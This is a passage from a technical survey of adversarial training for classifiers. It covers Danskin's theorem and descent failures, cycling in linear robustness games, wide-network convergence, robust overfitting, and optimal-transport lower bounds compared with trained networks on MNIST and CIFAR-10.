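The convex-gradient map improves accuracy under attack by more than seven points over standard adversarial training, but takes six times as long to train. Results from PGD and AutoAttack also agree much more closely on the resulting network, which makes masked gradients less likely. This agreement does not prove that the network is robust to perturbations neither attack tried, although the paper calls it a certificate of genuine robustness.

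Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that an attack falls short of the optimum by at least $\lambda$ times the distance it wastes. Consistent with this bound, the two new methods waste the least distance and produce the most robust networks. The pattern doesn't hold among the other methods. One wastes about seven times as much distance as standard adversarial training but still has a slightly higher AutoAttack accuracy (50.37%), so efficient transport is only part of what makes a training attack strong.

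### Text and embedding space

An attacker can change an image by any small amount, and training searches this same set of changes. For language models, the two sets do not match. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector called an embedding. An attacker can only replace, insert or delete tokens, but searching over these discrete changes is slow. Some methods therefore perturb the embeddings within a fixed radius, following the gradient as PGD does for images.

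Most points in the resulting ball are not the embedding of any token, so training may give up accuracy to resist inputs that nobody can type. The ball also leaves out some possible text changes, because a harmful replacement may have a distant embedding, and inserting a sentence adds new vectors instead of perturbing the existing ones.

Suppose embeddings were single numbers, with "large" at 0, "big" at 1, "huge" at 3 and "small" at $-2$. A ball of radius 0.5 around "large" contains no other word. A radius of 1 adds "big", but a ball wide enough to include "huge" also includes "small", which reverses the meaning. Training would then push the model to give the same answer for inputs with opposite meanings, much as in Imaizumi's regression example, where the label stayed the same while the true function changed.

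If the ball contained every replacement an attacker might make, the exact worst loss in the ball would be an upper bound on the worst loss from those replacements. But gradient search finds only a lower bound on the worst loss in the ball. The loss that training minimises can therefore be higher or lower than the worst loss real text can cause, and a stronger search in embedding space would not show which.

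## How well training finds the most robust network

Even if an oracle supplied the exact worst perturbation of every input at every step, training would still have to find the parameters with the lowest worst-case loss. Optimisation fails if the worst-case loss on the training data stays higher than other parameters would give. Generalisation fails if that loss is low on the training data but high on new data. A better optimiser fixes the first problem but can make the second worse.

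### Danskin's theorem

For one training example, let $g(\theta,\delta)$ be the loss at perturbation $\delta$, and let $\phi(\theta)=\max_\delta g(\theta,\delta)$ be the worst-case loss. Training should lower $\phi$, but each step uses the gradient of $g$ with the perturbation held fixed, although the worst perturbation changes with $\theta$. Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, describes when this is legitimate. It requires a closed and bounded perturbation set, a loss that is differentiable in $\theta$ for every $\delta$, and a gradient that varies continuously with both. The slope of $\phi$ in a direction $h$ is then

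$$\phi'(\theta;h)=\max_{\delta\in S^*(\theta)} h^\top\nabla_\theta\, g(\theta,\delta),$$

where $S^*(\theta)$ is the set of worst perturbations. If there is only one, the gradient of $\phi$ is simply the gradient of $g$ at that perturbation.

The line through the origin from the first regression example confirms this. With $x=3$, $y=5$, $\theta=2$ and radius 0.1, the worst-case error is $3\theta-5+0.1\,\theta$, which has slope 3.1 in $\theta$. Fixing the input at its worst value, 3.1, gives the error $3.1\,\theta-5$, which has the same slope.

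ReLU networks violate the theorem's differentiability condition, but Mądry and colleagues argue that the points where they aren't differentiable have measure zero and so never come up in training. They also argue that when an attack finds only a local maximum of the loss, the theorem still applies to a smaller perturbation set in which that maximum is global. A training step then lowers the loss at the adversarial example the attack found, but it may raise the loss at others.

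### Tied worst perturbations

Mądry and colleagues also drew a stronger conclusion from the theorem, that stepping against a nonzero gradient at any worst perturbation lowers $\phi$, even if several perturbations are equally bad. They showed that $\phi$ rises along the gradient and concluded that it must fall in the opposite direction. That is true of smooth functions, but ties create kinks like the one in $|\theta|$, which rises in both directions from zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which the step raises the worst-case loss at every learning rate.

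A small regression has the same property. The model predicts $a+bx$, the only training example is $x=0$, $y=0$, and the attacker may shift $x$ by up to 2, so the worst absolute error is $|a|+2|b|$. At $a=1$, $b=0$, the model ignores its input, and every perturbation gives an error of 1. Suppose the oracle returns $\delta=2$. The error there is $a+2b$, with gradient $(1,2)$, so a step with learning rate 0.1 gives $a=0.9$, $b=-0.2$. This lowers the error at $\delta=2$ to 0.5 but raises the error at $\delta=-2$ to 1.3. A smaller learning rate $\eta$ also increases the worst-case error, to $1+3\eta$.

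Latorre and colleagues propose a correction called Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which finds several worst perturbations. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that DDi then looks for the best weighted combination of their gradients. In the example, the gradients at $\delta=2$ and $\delta=-2$ are $(1,2)$ and $(1,-2)$. Their average is $(1,0)$, and a step in the opposite direction lowers the worst-case error to 0.9.

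Near ties cause the same trouble as exact ties at ordinary learning rates. At $a=1$, $b=0.001$, the worst perturbation is unique, yet any learning rate above about 0.0013 raises the worst-case error. Near ties also seem common in practice. *Challenges in Robust Machine Learning* (Cevher) shows that attacks on the same input from different starting points can end at clearly different perturbations with similar losses.

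The damage may still be small. In the example, the next ordinary step uses $\delta=-2$ and leads to $a=0.8$, $b=0$, the same point two DDi steps would have reached. Cevher (2023), one of DDi's inventors, concedes in the lecture slides *Mathematics of Data* that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice. On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that DDi raised robustness faster than PGD early in training, and more stably, for networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation (a layer that rescales its inputs). They found that PGD still worked better for networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, and say that current theory cannot explain why.

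The zigzag does no lasting harm in the regression because the loss is convex in the parameters. In that case, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) notes that the gradient at any worst perturbation is a subgradient of $\phi$, the slope of a plane that touches $\phi$ at the current point and never rises above it. A small enough step against a subgradient brings the parameters closer to the minimum even if it raises the loss. The first step above raised the error by 0.3 but reduced the distance to the best parameters, $(0,0)$, from 1 to 0.92. With suitably shrinking steps, adversarial training of a linear model therefore reaches its optimum despite ties, but this is not guaranteed for deep networks, whose loss is not convex in the parameters.

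### A linear classifier that never settles

That result requires small steps. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) studies a defender who instead retrains completely after each attack. The minimax theorem for classification shows that the game has the same value whichever player moves first, but it doesn't guarantee that players who take turns will reach the solution.

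The classifier is linear, with weights $w$, and the label $y$ is $1$ or $-1$. Given the label, each feature $x_i$ has mean $y\mu_i$ and is independent of the others. The attacker can change every feature by up to $\varepsilon$. A feature is non-robust if $|\mu_i|\le\varepsilon$, so that the attacker can cancel or reverse its average relation to the label. The defender minimises the hinge loss, $\max(0,1-y\,w^\top x)$, plus a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$. In each round, the attacker picks the worst perturbation for the current classifier, then the defender finds the best classifier for the perturbed data.

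Suppose $\varepsilon=0.02$ and a feature has mean $0.01y$. If its weight is positive, the attacker shifts its mean to $-0.01y$. The mean now has the opposite sign from $y$, so retraining gives the feature a negative weight. The attacker then shifts the mean to $0.03y$, and retraining makes the weight positive again. When $\lambda$ is large enough to keep every example's hinge loss positive, the best weight is the perturbed mean divided by $\lambda$, so the weight alternates forever between $-0.01/\lambda$ and $0.03/\lambda$.

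Balcan and colleagues prove that the weight of a non-robust feature cannot keep the same sign for two rounds, though it may become zero. To rule out convergence, they must also show that these weights do not all shrink to zero. Their proof requires bounded variances, $\varepsilon$ more than twice the mean of each non-robust feature, a large enough penalty, and enough of these features.

The game nevertheless has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by deviating. The attacker shifts each robust feature by the full $\varepsilon$ but each non-robust feature only by its own mean, which leaves it with mean zero and no use to the defender. The best classifier for these data gives every non-robust feature zero weight. Every equilibrium has this same classifier. (Pinot and colleagues found no deterministic equilibrium in their game, but their attacker avoids perturbations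 that do not change the prediction.)

The cycling and the counterexample to descent have the same cause. The robust classifier gives a feature zero weight, which makes all perturbations of that feature equally harmless. The usual formula for the worst perturbation cannot pick out the one that would keep the defender at the robust classifier.

Balcan and colleagues avoid the problem by minimising the exact worst-case objective. They substitute the formula for the worst perturbation into the loss and minimise over $w$, a method they call optimal adversarial training. This is the convex problem that defines adversarial training for linear models, and its solution also gives zero weight to non-robust features. The objective therefore has the right solution, but the alternating method fails to find it.

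In their first experiment, one robust feature matched the label 70% of the time, and about 2,000 non-robust features had the mean and $\varepsilon$ used above. Alternating training had 100% accuracy on clean data and 0% under attack. Optimal adversarial training had about 70% on both, as expected from a classifier that relies on the robust feature.

They also trained linear classifiers to distinguish the handwritten digits 0 and 1, with five gradient steps per round. At a radius of 64 on the 0–255 pixel scale, robust accuracy after ten rounds was about 20% for alternating training and 80% for the exact objective. At a radius of 96, the figures were 0% and about 50%. Both methods fell to 0% at 128, where an attacker can turn every image uniformly grey.

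With one gradient step per round, the two methods were about equally robust. A second step lowered the robust accuracy of alternating training by 10 percentage points, and a third brought the drop to almost 20. The agreement at one step follows from the formulas, although Balcan and colleagues call it surprising. Differentiating the exact objective gives the same gradient as fixing the worst perturbation first, so the methods differ only when the defender keeps using an old perturbation after the weights have changed. The standard training loop computes new perturbations before every step, so it avoids this kind of cycling.

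### Convergence of very wide networks

The main positive results for networks use extreme width to make the training loss almost convex. *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) studies deep ReLU networks whose parameters must stay near their random starting values. In that region, a very wide network is almost linear in its parameters, so a loss that is convex in the network's output is almost convex in the parameters when the perturbation is fixed. The paper also assumes that the loss is smooth and has bounded slope.

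Let $W^*$ be the parameters in the region with the lowest worst-case training loss. If the current network's loss on the current perturbations is higher than that worst-case loss, it is also higher than the loss of $W^*$ on the same perturbations, which cannot exceed the worst-case loss of $W^*$. A small gradient step then moves the parameters closer to $W^*$. Since the distance cannot fall below zero, the training loss under attack must at some step come close to the worst-case loss of $W^*$. This argument doesn't need the loss to fall at every step, so it still holds when several perturbations are equally bad.

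The theorem holds for any attack, but it bounds the training loss only under the attack used in training. If training uses PGD, a stronger attack may still succeed. If the "attack" leaves inputs unchanged, the theorem describes ordinary training. The required widths are also far from practical. For two layers and a gap of 0.1, the bound requires a width of order $10^{11}$ or more, ignoring unknown constants.

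The result would mean little if no network near the starting point were robust. Gao and colleagues prove that one exists, but their proof requires a network whose width grows exponentially with the input dimension. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues, 2020) reduces this to polynomial growth for ReLU networks. Li and Telgarsky point out that the proof of the polynomial bound requires strongly separated training data.

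A robust fit also needs more capacity than an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues measure capacity by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of models can label in every possible way. A class that can fit any $n$ samples robustly in $d$ dimensions has a VC dimension of at least order $nd$. For an ordinary fit, order $n\log n$ is enough. For a data set the size of CIFAR-10, $nd$ is about 150 million and $n\log n$ is about half a million.

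Experiments by Mądry and colleagues also indicate that capacity matters. Some of their small networks predicted the same class for every image when trained against PGD, although ordinary training made them accurate. The optimisation may have failed, or the networks may have been too small to represent anything more robust. On CIFAR-10, making an adversarially trained network ten times wider raised clean accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3%, but raised accuracy under a 20-step attack only from 43.7% to 45.8%.

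*Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) proves that alternating gradient steps reach an approximate equilibrium when both players are wide networks with one hidden layer. The players' outputs must interact only through a bilinear term, and each player needs a strongly convex penalty on its own outputs. These penalties prevent the endless cycling that a purely bilinear game allows. In standard adversarial training, however, the perturbation passes through the classifier, so the loss does not have this form. The theorem also requires a width that grows like $n^3/d$, which is about 40 billion units for CIFAR-10, ignoring constants.

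### Nearly optimal error on new data

Li and Telgarsky's theorem shows that a trained network with one hidden layer can approach the lowest possible adversarial risk, which measures performance on new data as well as the training set. The theorem assumes the oracle, two classes and the logistic loss, and only the first layer is trained. Training stops when the weights have moved a set distance from their starting values, and the user keeps the network with the lowest worst-case training loss so far. Choosing that distance requires knowing how far a good network is from the starting values, though Li and Telgarsky suggest that a validation set could replace this knowledge.

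Unlike Gao and colleagues, they have to limit the network's width $m$. A wider network is closer to linear, which helps optimisation, but under attack it also loosens the bound on the difference between training and test loss. The bound contains a term of order $\sqrt{\tau m/n}$, where $\tau$ is the largest Euclidean perturbation and $n$ the number of training examples, and this term disappears without an attack. Their convergence result sets $m=\sqrt n$, about 220 hidden units for 50,000 examples.

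The theorem guarantees little at realistic sample sizes. Under the settings used in the convergence result, the slowest term in the bound shrinks like $n^{-1/36}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving it takes about 69 billion times as much data. Real networks may do much better than this upper bound.

The guarantee is for the logistic loss rather than classification error. Li and Telgarsky prove that, with the best decision threshold, the excess classification error is at most about 1.2 times the square root of the excess loss, so an excess loss of 0.01 means at most about 12 percentage points of excess error. They leave open whether training with PGD instead of the oracle could give a similar guarantee, and whether early stopping is necessary.

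### Robust overfitting

Experiments suggest that stopping training early matters a great deal for robustness. In *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a network against perturbations of size 8 on the 0–255 scale and reduced the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first reduction, the test error under a 10-step PGD attack was 43.2%. By the end of training it had risen to 51.4%, which was a failure to generalise, since the loss on perturbed training images had kept falling.

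The two Gaussian classes from the classification example show that overfitting can occur even with a perfect attack. The centres are again 2 from the origin, the perturbation radius is 0.5, and there are five training examples per dimension. Gradient descent on a linear classifier starts with all weights at zero, where perturbations have no effect, so the first step points along the average of the examples, with the signs of one class flipped. In high dimensions, the error under attack after this step is 6.1% on the training data and 7.3% on new data. If training continues, the perturbed cross-entropy approaches zero and the classifier approaches the one with the largest margin, whose error under attack is 0% on the training data and 13.6% on new data.

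The optimisation works here. The objective is convex, the worst perturbation has a formula, and the training loss approaches its lowest possible value. With only two classes, cross-entropy is also the right objective for the attacker. The wrong attack objective, which Robey and colleagues blame for robust overfitting, therefore cannot fully explain it, though it may explain part of the overfitting with ten classes.

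According to a result of Fu and Wang cited by Hou and colleagues, prolonged adversarial training also makes very wide networks less robust. Linear models offer a possible explanation. In the Gaussian problem, and in regression with a radius below the interpolation threshold, adversarial training run to completion reaches the same solution as ordinary training, so the attack no longer affects the solution.

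The simplest remedy is to keep the checkpoint that does best under attack on separate validation images. This means deliberately choosing a network over others with a lower training loss. According to Li and Telgarsky, Rice and colleagues found that plain PGD training with early stopping performs as well as many later improvements to the method.

Stopping early also removes most of the advantage that BETA training has over PGD training and TRADES at the end of training. Cevher's lecture slides show the same for MART, a variant that gives more weight to misclassified examples. At its best checkpoint, MART's accuracy under the strongest attack tested was 44.8%, within half a percentage point of BETA training with 10 or 20 steps. By the end of training, it had fallen to 41.1%.

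More data, such as the synthetic images that many leading defences use, addresses the problem directly. In the Gaussian example, once there are more than about six examples per dimension, the training loss can no longer approach zero and the training radius affects the solution again.

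## Measured distance between trained networks and the known optimum

Nobody knows the lowest possible adversarial risk for the photographs in the U-net experiments. In classification, however, researchers can get an exact reference point either by computing the lowest possible error on a given training set or by generating images from a distribution they specify.

### Pairs that an attacker can make identical

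If the perturbation balls around a positive and a negative input overlap, the attacker can move both inputs to the same point. A classifier has to give that point a single label, so it gets at least one of the two wrong. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) uses this to set a lower bound on the error of every possible classifier. It pairs off as many conflicting inputs as possible without using any input twice, and any classifier makes at least one error on each pair.

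Four points lie on a line, with positives at 0 and 2 and negatives at 1 and 5. With a radius of 0.6, two balls overlap if their centres are at most 1.2 apart. The point at 1 conflicts with both positives, but the two conflicting pairs share that point, so only one pair counts towards the lower bound on the error, which is 1/4. Labelling everything below 3.5 positive achieves this bound, since it misclassifies only the point at 1 and gets the other three right throughout their balls. With a radius of 1.6, the points at 2 and 5 also conflict. The pairs 0 with 1 and 2 with 5 have no point in common, so the error is at least 1/2, and a constant prediction achieves it.

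With two classes, some classifier always attains the bound. By König's theorem, the largest number of conflicting pairs that share no points equals the smallest number of points whose removal leaves no conflicts. A classifier can then correctly label the whole ball around every remaining point.

Bhagoji and colleagues computed the bound for Euclidean attacks on 2,000 training images from each of two classes. The classes were the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST, two kinds of clothing in Fashion-MNIST, and cats and horses in CIFAR-10. They also attacked adversarially trained networks on the same images. The networks' error was above the optimum, and the gap grew with the attack radius. Beyond a radius of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10, training did not converge.

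For CIFAR-10, Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021), in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, used 5,000 images from each of the same two classes and found that the optimal loss stays at zero up to a radius of about 4. Between radii of 1.5 and 4, adversarial training did not find a classifier that makes no errors on the training images under attack, even though one exists.

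For maximum-norm attacks, the bound is almost always zero. On the two CIFAR-10 classes, it stays zero up to a radius of 0.2 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, more than six times the standard radius of 8/255.

### Three and ten classes

*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to more classes. Each training example has a value $q$, the probability that the classifier labels it correctly under the worst attack. If the balls around several examples from different classes share a point, the classifier's probabilities at that point add up to 1, so the examples' values of $q$ can add up to at most 1. Maximising the average $q$ under these constraints is a linear programme. For the three corners of the triangle in the classification game, the solution is $q=1/2$ each.

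The number of constraints grows quickly with the radius, but most of them do not affect the bound. On the full CIFAR-10 training set at radius 3, adding constraints from about 3 million groups of three examples and 10 million groups of four did not change the bound computed from pairs alone.

The exact comparison used 1,000 images each of planes, birds and ships from CIFAR-10. Dai and colleagues trained a large network with TRADES, which did better here than standard adversarial training. At a radius where the lowest possible error is close to zero, the network's error was about 60%, compared with 67% for random guessing among the three classes. The true error could be higher, because the attack may have missed some perturbations.

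One remedy, using larger networks, improved the fit to the training images at radius 1 but generally not at larger radii. The other, leaving out the examples that even the optimal classifier cannot get right, raised the error at radius 3 from 57% to 64%.

For all ten classes, Dai and colleagues also list the best networks with certified robustness to Euclidean attacks:

| Data | Radius | Lowest possible error on training set | Best certified error |
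| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 1.52 | about 0% | 27% |
| MNIST | 2.0 | about 0% | 44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | about 0% | 60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | about 0% | 80% |

These gaps are harder to interpret because certified errors are only upper bounds and, since they are normally computed on test images, also include any failure to generalise.

In the last row, the lowest possible training error is about zero at a Euclidean radius of 2. The standard maximum-norm attack on CIFAR-10 moves an image by a Euclidean distance of at most 1.74, so the lowest possible training error is about zero for this attack too. Conflicts between training images therefore explain almost none of a network's training error at the standard radius.

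### Cross-entropy and the remaining gap

Part of the gap might come from using cross-entropy as a surrogate loss. To check this, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021) computed the lowest possible perturbed cross-entropy by minimising the average of $-\log q$ under the same constraints on $q$. For the four points with radius 0.6, the minimum is about 0.48, reached when $q$ is $2/3$ for the positives at 0 and 2, $1/3$ for the negative at 1 and 1 for the isolated negative.

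They compared this optimum with a ResNet-18 trained on two Fashion-MNIST classes. A constant prediction of one half has a loss of 0.693.

| Radius | Lowest possible loss | Adversarial training | Training with soft labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.6 | 0.305 | 0.349 | 0.326 |
| 5.0 | 0.401 | 0.451 | 0.419 |

Soft labels replace each image's certain label with the optimal probabilities, while keeping the probability of the correct class at or above a minimum. They reduced the gap to the optimum by about half or more. A larger network, ResNet-101, reduced the loss at radius 5 from 0.45 to 0.42, but trying more than 15 activation functions made no significant difference.

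The gap in classification error was larger than the gap in cross-entropy. Some of the excess errors may therefore come from using cross-entropy as a surrogate loss, but the networks had not minimised cross-entropy either. The loss on test images was within 0.005 of the loss on training images, so overfitting was not the problem on this task. On CIFAR-10, the gap in cross-entropy was much larger.

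### Why the optimum on a sample can be too low

Comparing a network's training error with the lowest possible training error is fair, because both are measured on the same images. The lowest possible error on new images may be much higher. It cannot be lower than the lowest possible training error averaged over samples, because the best classifier for the whole distribution is also available for every sample.

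The matching method can greatly underestimate the optimal error, as the two Gaussian classes from the classification game show. Their centres are 2 from the origin, so an attacker with a Euclidean radius of 2 can make the classes identical, and no classifier can then have an error below 50%. In a sample of 2,500 examples per class in 1,000 dimensions, however, the closest two examples from different classes are about 40 apart, so the balls around them don't overlap until the radius reaches about 20. The matching method therefore gives an optimal error of zero at radii up to about ten times the radius that makes the classes identical.

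Bhagoji and colleagues found the same effect in simulations with Gaussian data, where the gap between the sample optimum and the true optimum grew with the dimension. It also appears in real images. For the MNIST digits 1, 4 and 7 at radius 3, Dai and colleagues found a lowest possible error of 8.8% with 1,000 images per class and 11.0% with the full training set, which is about six times as large. At radius 2, the lowest possible error rose from 0.20% to 0.45%.

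CIFAR-10 images are farther apart. The average distance from an image to the nearest one in another class is between 8.2 and 10.9, depending on the class, so the ball around a typical image doesn't touch a ball from another class until the radius exceeds 4. More images would bring the nearest neighbours closer, but we can't tell how close from the existing 50,000.

### Bounds that use the whole distribution

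Dohmatob and, separately, Mahloujifar and colleagues derived bounds in 2019 that rely on assumptions about the distribution instead of sampling. They use a property of some distributions that Bhagoji and colleagues call the blow-up property, which means that every set with large enough probability lies within a short distance of almost all inputs. If a classifier's errors form such a set, an attacker can move almost any input into it.

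For a Gaussian class with variance 1 in every direction, the sharpest bound of this kind comes from a classical inequality. A classifier that gets a fraction $p$ of the class wrong without an attack must get at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)+\varepsilon\big)$$

wrong under a Euclidean attack of radius $\varepsilon$. With $p=2.3\%$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, this is 6.7%, exactly the error of the linear rule in the classification game. With $\varepsilon=4$, it is 97.7%. In 1,000 dimensions a typical input has length 32, so a perturbation an eighth as long is enough to fool any classifier with that clean error almost every time.

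These bounds depend on the clean error and disappear when it is zero. Bhagoji and colleagues point out that the clean error is zero in their MNIST experiments, where matching can still give a positive bound.

Matching also has a version for whole distributions. For two equally common classes, pair the full distributions so that as few pairs as possible are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. If $c$ is the remaining fraction of such pairs, the lowest possible error is $(1-c)/2$. By Markov's inequality, $c$ is at most the Wasserstein distance $W_1$ between the classes divided by $2\varepsilon$, so every classifier has an error of at least

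$$\frac12\Big(1-\frac{W_1}{2\varepsilon}\Big).$$

This bound does not depend on the classifier or its clean error, but it can be loose. For the Gaussian classes, $W_1=4$, so the bound is zero at $\varepsilon=2$, although the true optimum is 50%. Applying either approach to photographs requires knowledge of their distribution that is hard to get from a sample.

### Images from a known distribution

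In *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, Richardson and Weiss (2020) made their own image distributions. They fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the images of each class, with each Gaussian concentrated near a low-dimensional plane in pixel space, and sampled new, slightly blurred images from these mixtures. They built 12 data sets of faces, such as smiling against not smiling, and three of handwritten digits. Because the densities of both classes are known, the most accurate classifier picks the class with the higher density.

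This classifier is optimal when there is no attack, but whether it is also robust depends on the shape of the classes. If all the Gaussians have the same small variance away from their planes and comparable spread along them, the optimal classifier resists perturbations up to half the distance between the planes of different classes. If one class is much thinner than the other in some direction, a tiny perturbation in that direction can change the prediction.

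A robust classifier can exist even when the most accurate classifier is vulnerable to attack. Suppose two equally common classes are centred at 0 on a line, one with standard deviation 0.01 and the other with 1. The most accurate rule assigns inputs within 0.03 of the centre to the narrower class and has an error of 1.3%. An attacker who can move inputs by up to 0.1 raises this error to 55%. Assigning inputs within 0.13 of the centre to the narrower class instead reduces the error under attack to 9%, but increases the error without an attack to 5%.

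In the symmetric data sets, the most accurate classifier is almost always right and hard to fool, so it is close to the robust optimum at moderate radii. Richardson and Weiss trained ordinary convolutional networks on these images, along with two support vector machines (SVMs), an older kind of classifier trained to separate classes by a wide margin. One SVM was linear, and the other used a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which compares an input with training examples by distance. The table gives the average Euclidean size of the perturbations that changed a correct prediction.

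| Task | Optimal classifier | Ordinary network | Linear SVM | RBF SVM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smiling | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Eyeglasses | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.39 |
| Heavy makeup | 3.07 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 2.36 |
| Digits 0 and 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.69 |
| Digits 4 and 5 | 3.16 | 2.22 | 1.02 | 2.83 |

On faces, perturbations below about 1.5 are almost invisible, while those around 3 visibly change the image. In all 15 data sets, the networks classified 98% to 100% of clean images correctly but were more vulnerable than the optimal classifier. Using wider or deeper networks, or up to a million training images, brought no significant improvement.

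Richardson and Weiss also trained networks with TRADES at three strengths. Only one strength made the networks robust, and it reduced their clean accuracy significantly below that of the optimal classifier and the RBF SVM. The RBF SVM averaged 96% on clean images, so a good trade-off was learnable from the available data, but TRADES did not reach it with these networks and settings.

The results may not carry over fully to real photographs, whose classes can differ in shape. Networks trained on the synthetic faces did fairly well on real ones, averaging about five percentage points lower accuracy than networks trained on real faces. On pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, the RBF SVM was again harder to fool than an ordinary network, but its clean accuracy was 7% lower on average.

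### Current accuracy and the effect of scale

Recent networks are much more robust than those in the early comparisons, and at the standard radii they keep most of their clean accuracy. In *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust networks with ordinarily trained ones, the robust models correctly classify 82% to 94% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 27% to 64% under AutoAttack with maximum-norm perturbations of size 8. The strongest published result is higher, at about 74%, reported by Bartoldson and colleagues in 2024.

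For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the standard radius is 4 on the same scale. The MeanSparse Swin-L network reaches 62.12% accuracy under attack and 78.80% on clean images.

*VanillaBench* compared robust CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary networks of the same architecture and found that the robust ones were 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points less accurate on clean images.

Bartoldson and colleagues also studied how robustness depends on scale by training networks of different sizes on large sets of synthetic images. According to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), they found that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises with both model and data size but levels off near 90%. That level is a projection, well above any score in the study. Part of the remaining error comes from invalid attacked images, which no longer show their original class and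 also fool people. From a small test, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that human accuracy under attack would also level off near 90%. Other work cited in the 2025 paper found that larger models are generally more robust on ImageNet too, and that better synthetic images make adversarial training more efficient.

### Data, model size, optimisation or the problem itself

At large Euclidean radii on CIFAR-10, networks get more than half of the training images wrong even though a classifier with almost no errors exists, so a lack of data cannot explain the shortfall. Either the networks cannot represent a good enough classifier, or training fails to find one. Larger networks did not help beyond radius 1, which suggests that optimisation is the problem, but Dai and colleagues tested only three sizes of one architecture and leave both explanations open.

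Generalisation matters more at the standard maximum-norm radius, as robust overfitting shows. More data helps, but Richardson and Weiss's experiments suggest that the learning method matters too, because the RBF SVM found a more robust rule than the networks did from the same images.

If the scaling study's projection is right, larger models and more data could remove about 16 of the 26 percentage points of error that its best network had on CIFAR-10, and the other 10 are a limit for this family of methods. The study does not show how many of the 16 points a better training method would recover at the present scale. Some of the 10 points are unavoidable for any method because the attack has changed what the image shows, but the projection does not prove that all of them are.
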